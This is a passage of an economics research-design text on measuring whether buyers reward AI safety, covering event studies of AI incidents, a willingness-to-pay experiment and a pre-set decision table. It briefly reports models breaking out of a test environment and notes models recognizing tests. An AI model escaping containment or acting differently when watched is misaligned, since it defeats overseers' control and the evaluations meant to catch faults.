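An event study compares sales before and after an unexpected piece of news. The investigator should choose the events before looking at the sales data. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) provides a starting point, with 1,901 AI incidents matched to the companies involved. For each event, the investigator needs the date the public learned of it, which may be months after the failure.

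The next step is to estimate what would have happened without the news, usually by following similar products that it didn't affect. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) did this for AI companions by comparing Reddit communities for the affected apps with control communities. Some sales data are free. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes 14 series from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, on the share of businesses that pay for AI. Some of the series are broken down by provider, and all of them leave out free use.

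The summer of 2026 shows how this design can fail. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, and AISI published its report on Mythos 5 on August 4. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* shows that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 0.34 points in August, to 43.8 percent, while OpenAI's rose by 0.09 points. Customers don't seem to have left either company in large numbers. But neither can serve as a comparison for the other, because both had bad news within ten days. Both also cut prices around that time.

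Anthropic's share barely moved in September and rose by 1.1 points in October, so ordinary monthly changes could easily hide a small customer reaction, such as a loss of half a point. Counting customers can also miss a large drop in spending. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If a few of them halved their spending, the share of businesses paying for AI wouldn't change.

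The choice of measure also matters when studying consumers. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's US uninstalls nearly quadrupled in a day after OpenAI announced the deal in February 2026. But its daily US users were only 2 percent below the previous week. The uninstalls show that some customers will leave a company over its values, although the deal wasn't an alignment failure.

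Some failures may attract customers. In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, faced worldwide criticism because people were using it to make sexualized images of women and minors without their consent. Its share of the US market rose from 14 to 17.8 percent that month, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Kantrowitz (2026) writes that downloads surged as the news broke. The victims weren't the customers, so this case fits the third-party explanation better than the lemons one.

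Even a long list of events may not be enough to detect a change. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reported incidents involving self-driving cars in the six months before and after each of 17 events, such as fatal crashes and new rules. Reports rose by nearly two standard deviations after one 2017 policy, but that rise could still have been chance.

### Asking buyers to pay for safety

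Buyers who ignore a fault may not know about it or may not care. A purchasing experiment can distinguish between these explanations by controlling what buyers know. The investigator offers everyone the same models and randomly assigns each person to one of four groups.

- Buyers in the control group see each model's price and capability.
- Other buyers also see failure rates from an independent test, and learn that they would bear any damage.
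- A third group sees only the developer's own claim that its model is safe.
- The remaining buyers see the independent failure rates, but learn that strangers would bear the damage.

If independent test results raise bids for the safer model but the developer's own claim doesn't, buyers want safety but can't trust the seller's word, as in a lemons market. If bids fall back when the damage falls on strangers instead of the buyer, better information alone won't protect those strangers.

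Studies should have people spend real money. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models. The computer then picked one model, at a price the bids couldn't affect. Someone who bid $8 for a model priced at $3 would get it for $3, and someone who bid $3 for one priced at $4 would get nothing. Bidding too low risks missing a good deal and bidding too high risks overpaying, so participants do best by bidding what the model is worth to them.

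If bids typically vary by $10 from person to person, detecting a $2 difference between two groups takes about 390 people in each, or nearly 1,600 in all. That is more than usual for a study of what customers value in a product, which *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) says typically needs hundreds of people, thousands of dollars and several weeks.

No published experiment seems to have measured what people will pay for a better-aligned model in this way. The closest is *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), which asked people to choose between hypothetical AI plans that differed in price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained on them and whether answers contained sponsored content. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid close to the ideal amount for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak.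 But no test can guarantee that a model will behave well, and people may pay much less to reduce a risk than to eliminate it.

Experiments like this probably overstate demand for safety, because a buyer who sees only three facts about a product will consider all of them. Stated values can also predict spending poorly. When *LifeVal* (2026) compared what people said they would pay for AI help with outside measures such as household spending, the outside measures explained only about 40 percent of the variation. Because a few businesses provide most of the revenue, the experiment should include people who buy AI for large companies, though they are much harder to recruit.

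### A decision table fixed in advance

Before opening the first batch, the investigator should publish what each result would mean and name one main trait to test. Testing ten unrelated traits at the 5 percent level gives a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

The study also needs to define a decline across the market. If four developers each release two new models during the study, there are eight changes from one model to the next. If each change were equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, at least six would be declines about 14 percent of the time, and at least seven about 4 percent. A reasonable rule would therefore require at least seven declines. Running more trials on each model wouldn't lower this threshold, because it depends on the number of developers and releases.

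In the table, "informed buyers" are the buyers in the purchasing experiment who see independent test results. The premium is how much more customers in the real market pay for a safer model than for a matched one.

| Hidden quality | What buyers pay | What developers do | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls repeatedly, and most in traits that customers discover last | Informed buyers would pay more, but the premium is small and keeps shrinking | Careful developers cut safety work or leave, and then others do the same | Supports lemons-style unraveling |
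| Falls in traits that developers weren't measuring | Informed buyers would pay more | Developers fix the fault once a test reveals it, before sales change | Points to developers' own ignorance |
| Falls mainly where strangers bear the damage | Informed buyers pay little or nothing extra | Developers respond to lawsuits and rules, but not to published test results | Points to harm to third parties |
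| Falls most in models launched soon after a rival's | Informed buyers would pay more, but being first is worth more to the developer | Developers test less when a rival launches, and more when rivals agree to wait | Points to a race |
| Holds steady or improves, including when models show no sign of recognizing the test | The premium holds steady or grows | Developers maintain their safety work and hold back models that fail | Counts against unraveling and against the rival explanations |
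| Seems to improve, but models recognize the test more often | Any result | Any response | Supports no conclusion until someone checks records of ordinary work |

Results may match one row of the table for coding agents and another for consumer chatbots, so the investigator should apply the table to each market separately. If a result fits no row, the investigator should report it as unexplained and publish any new row before collecting the next round of data.
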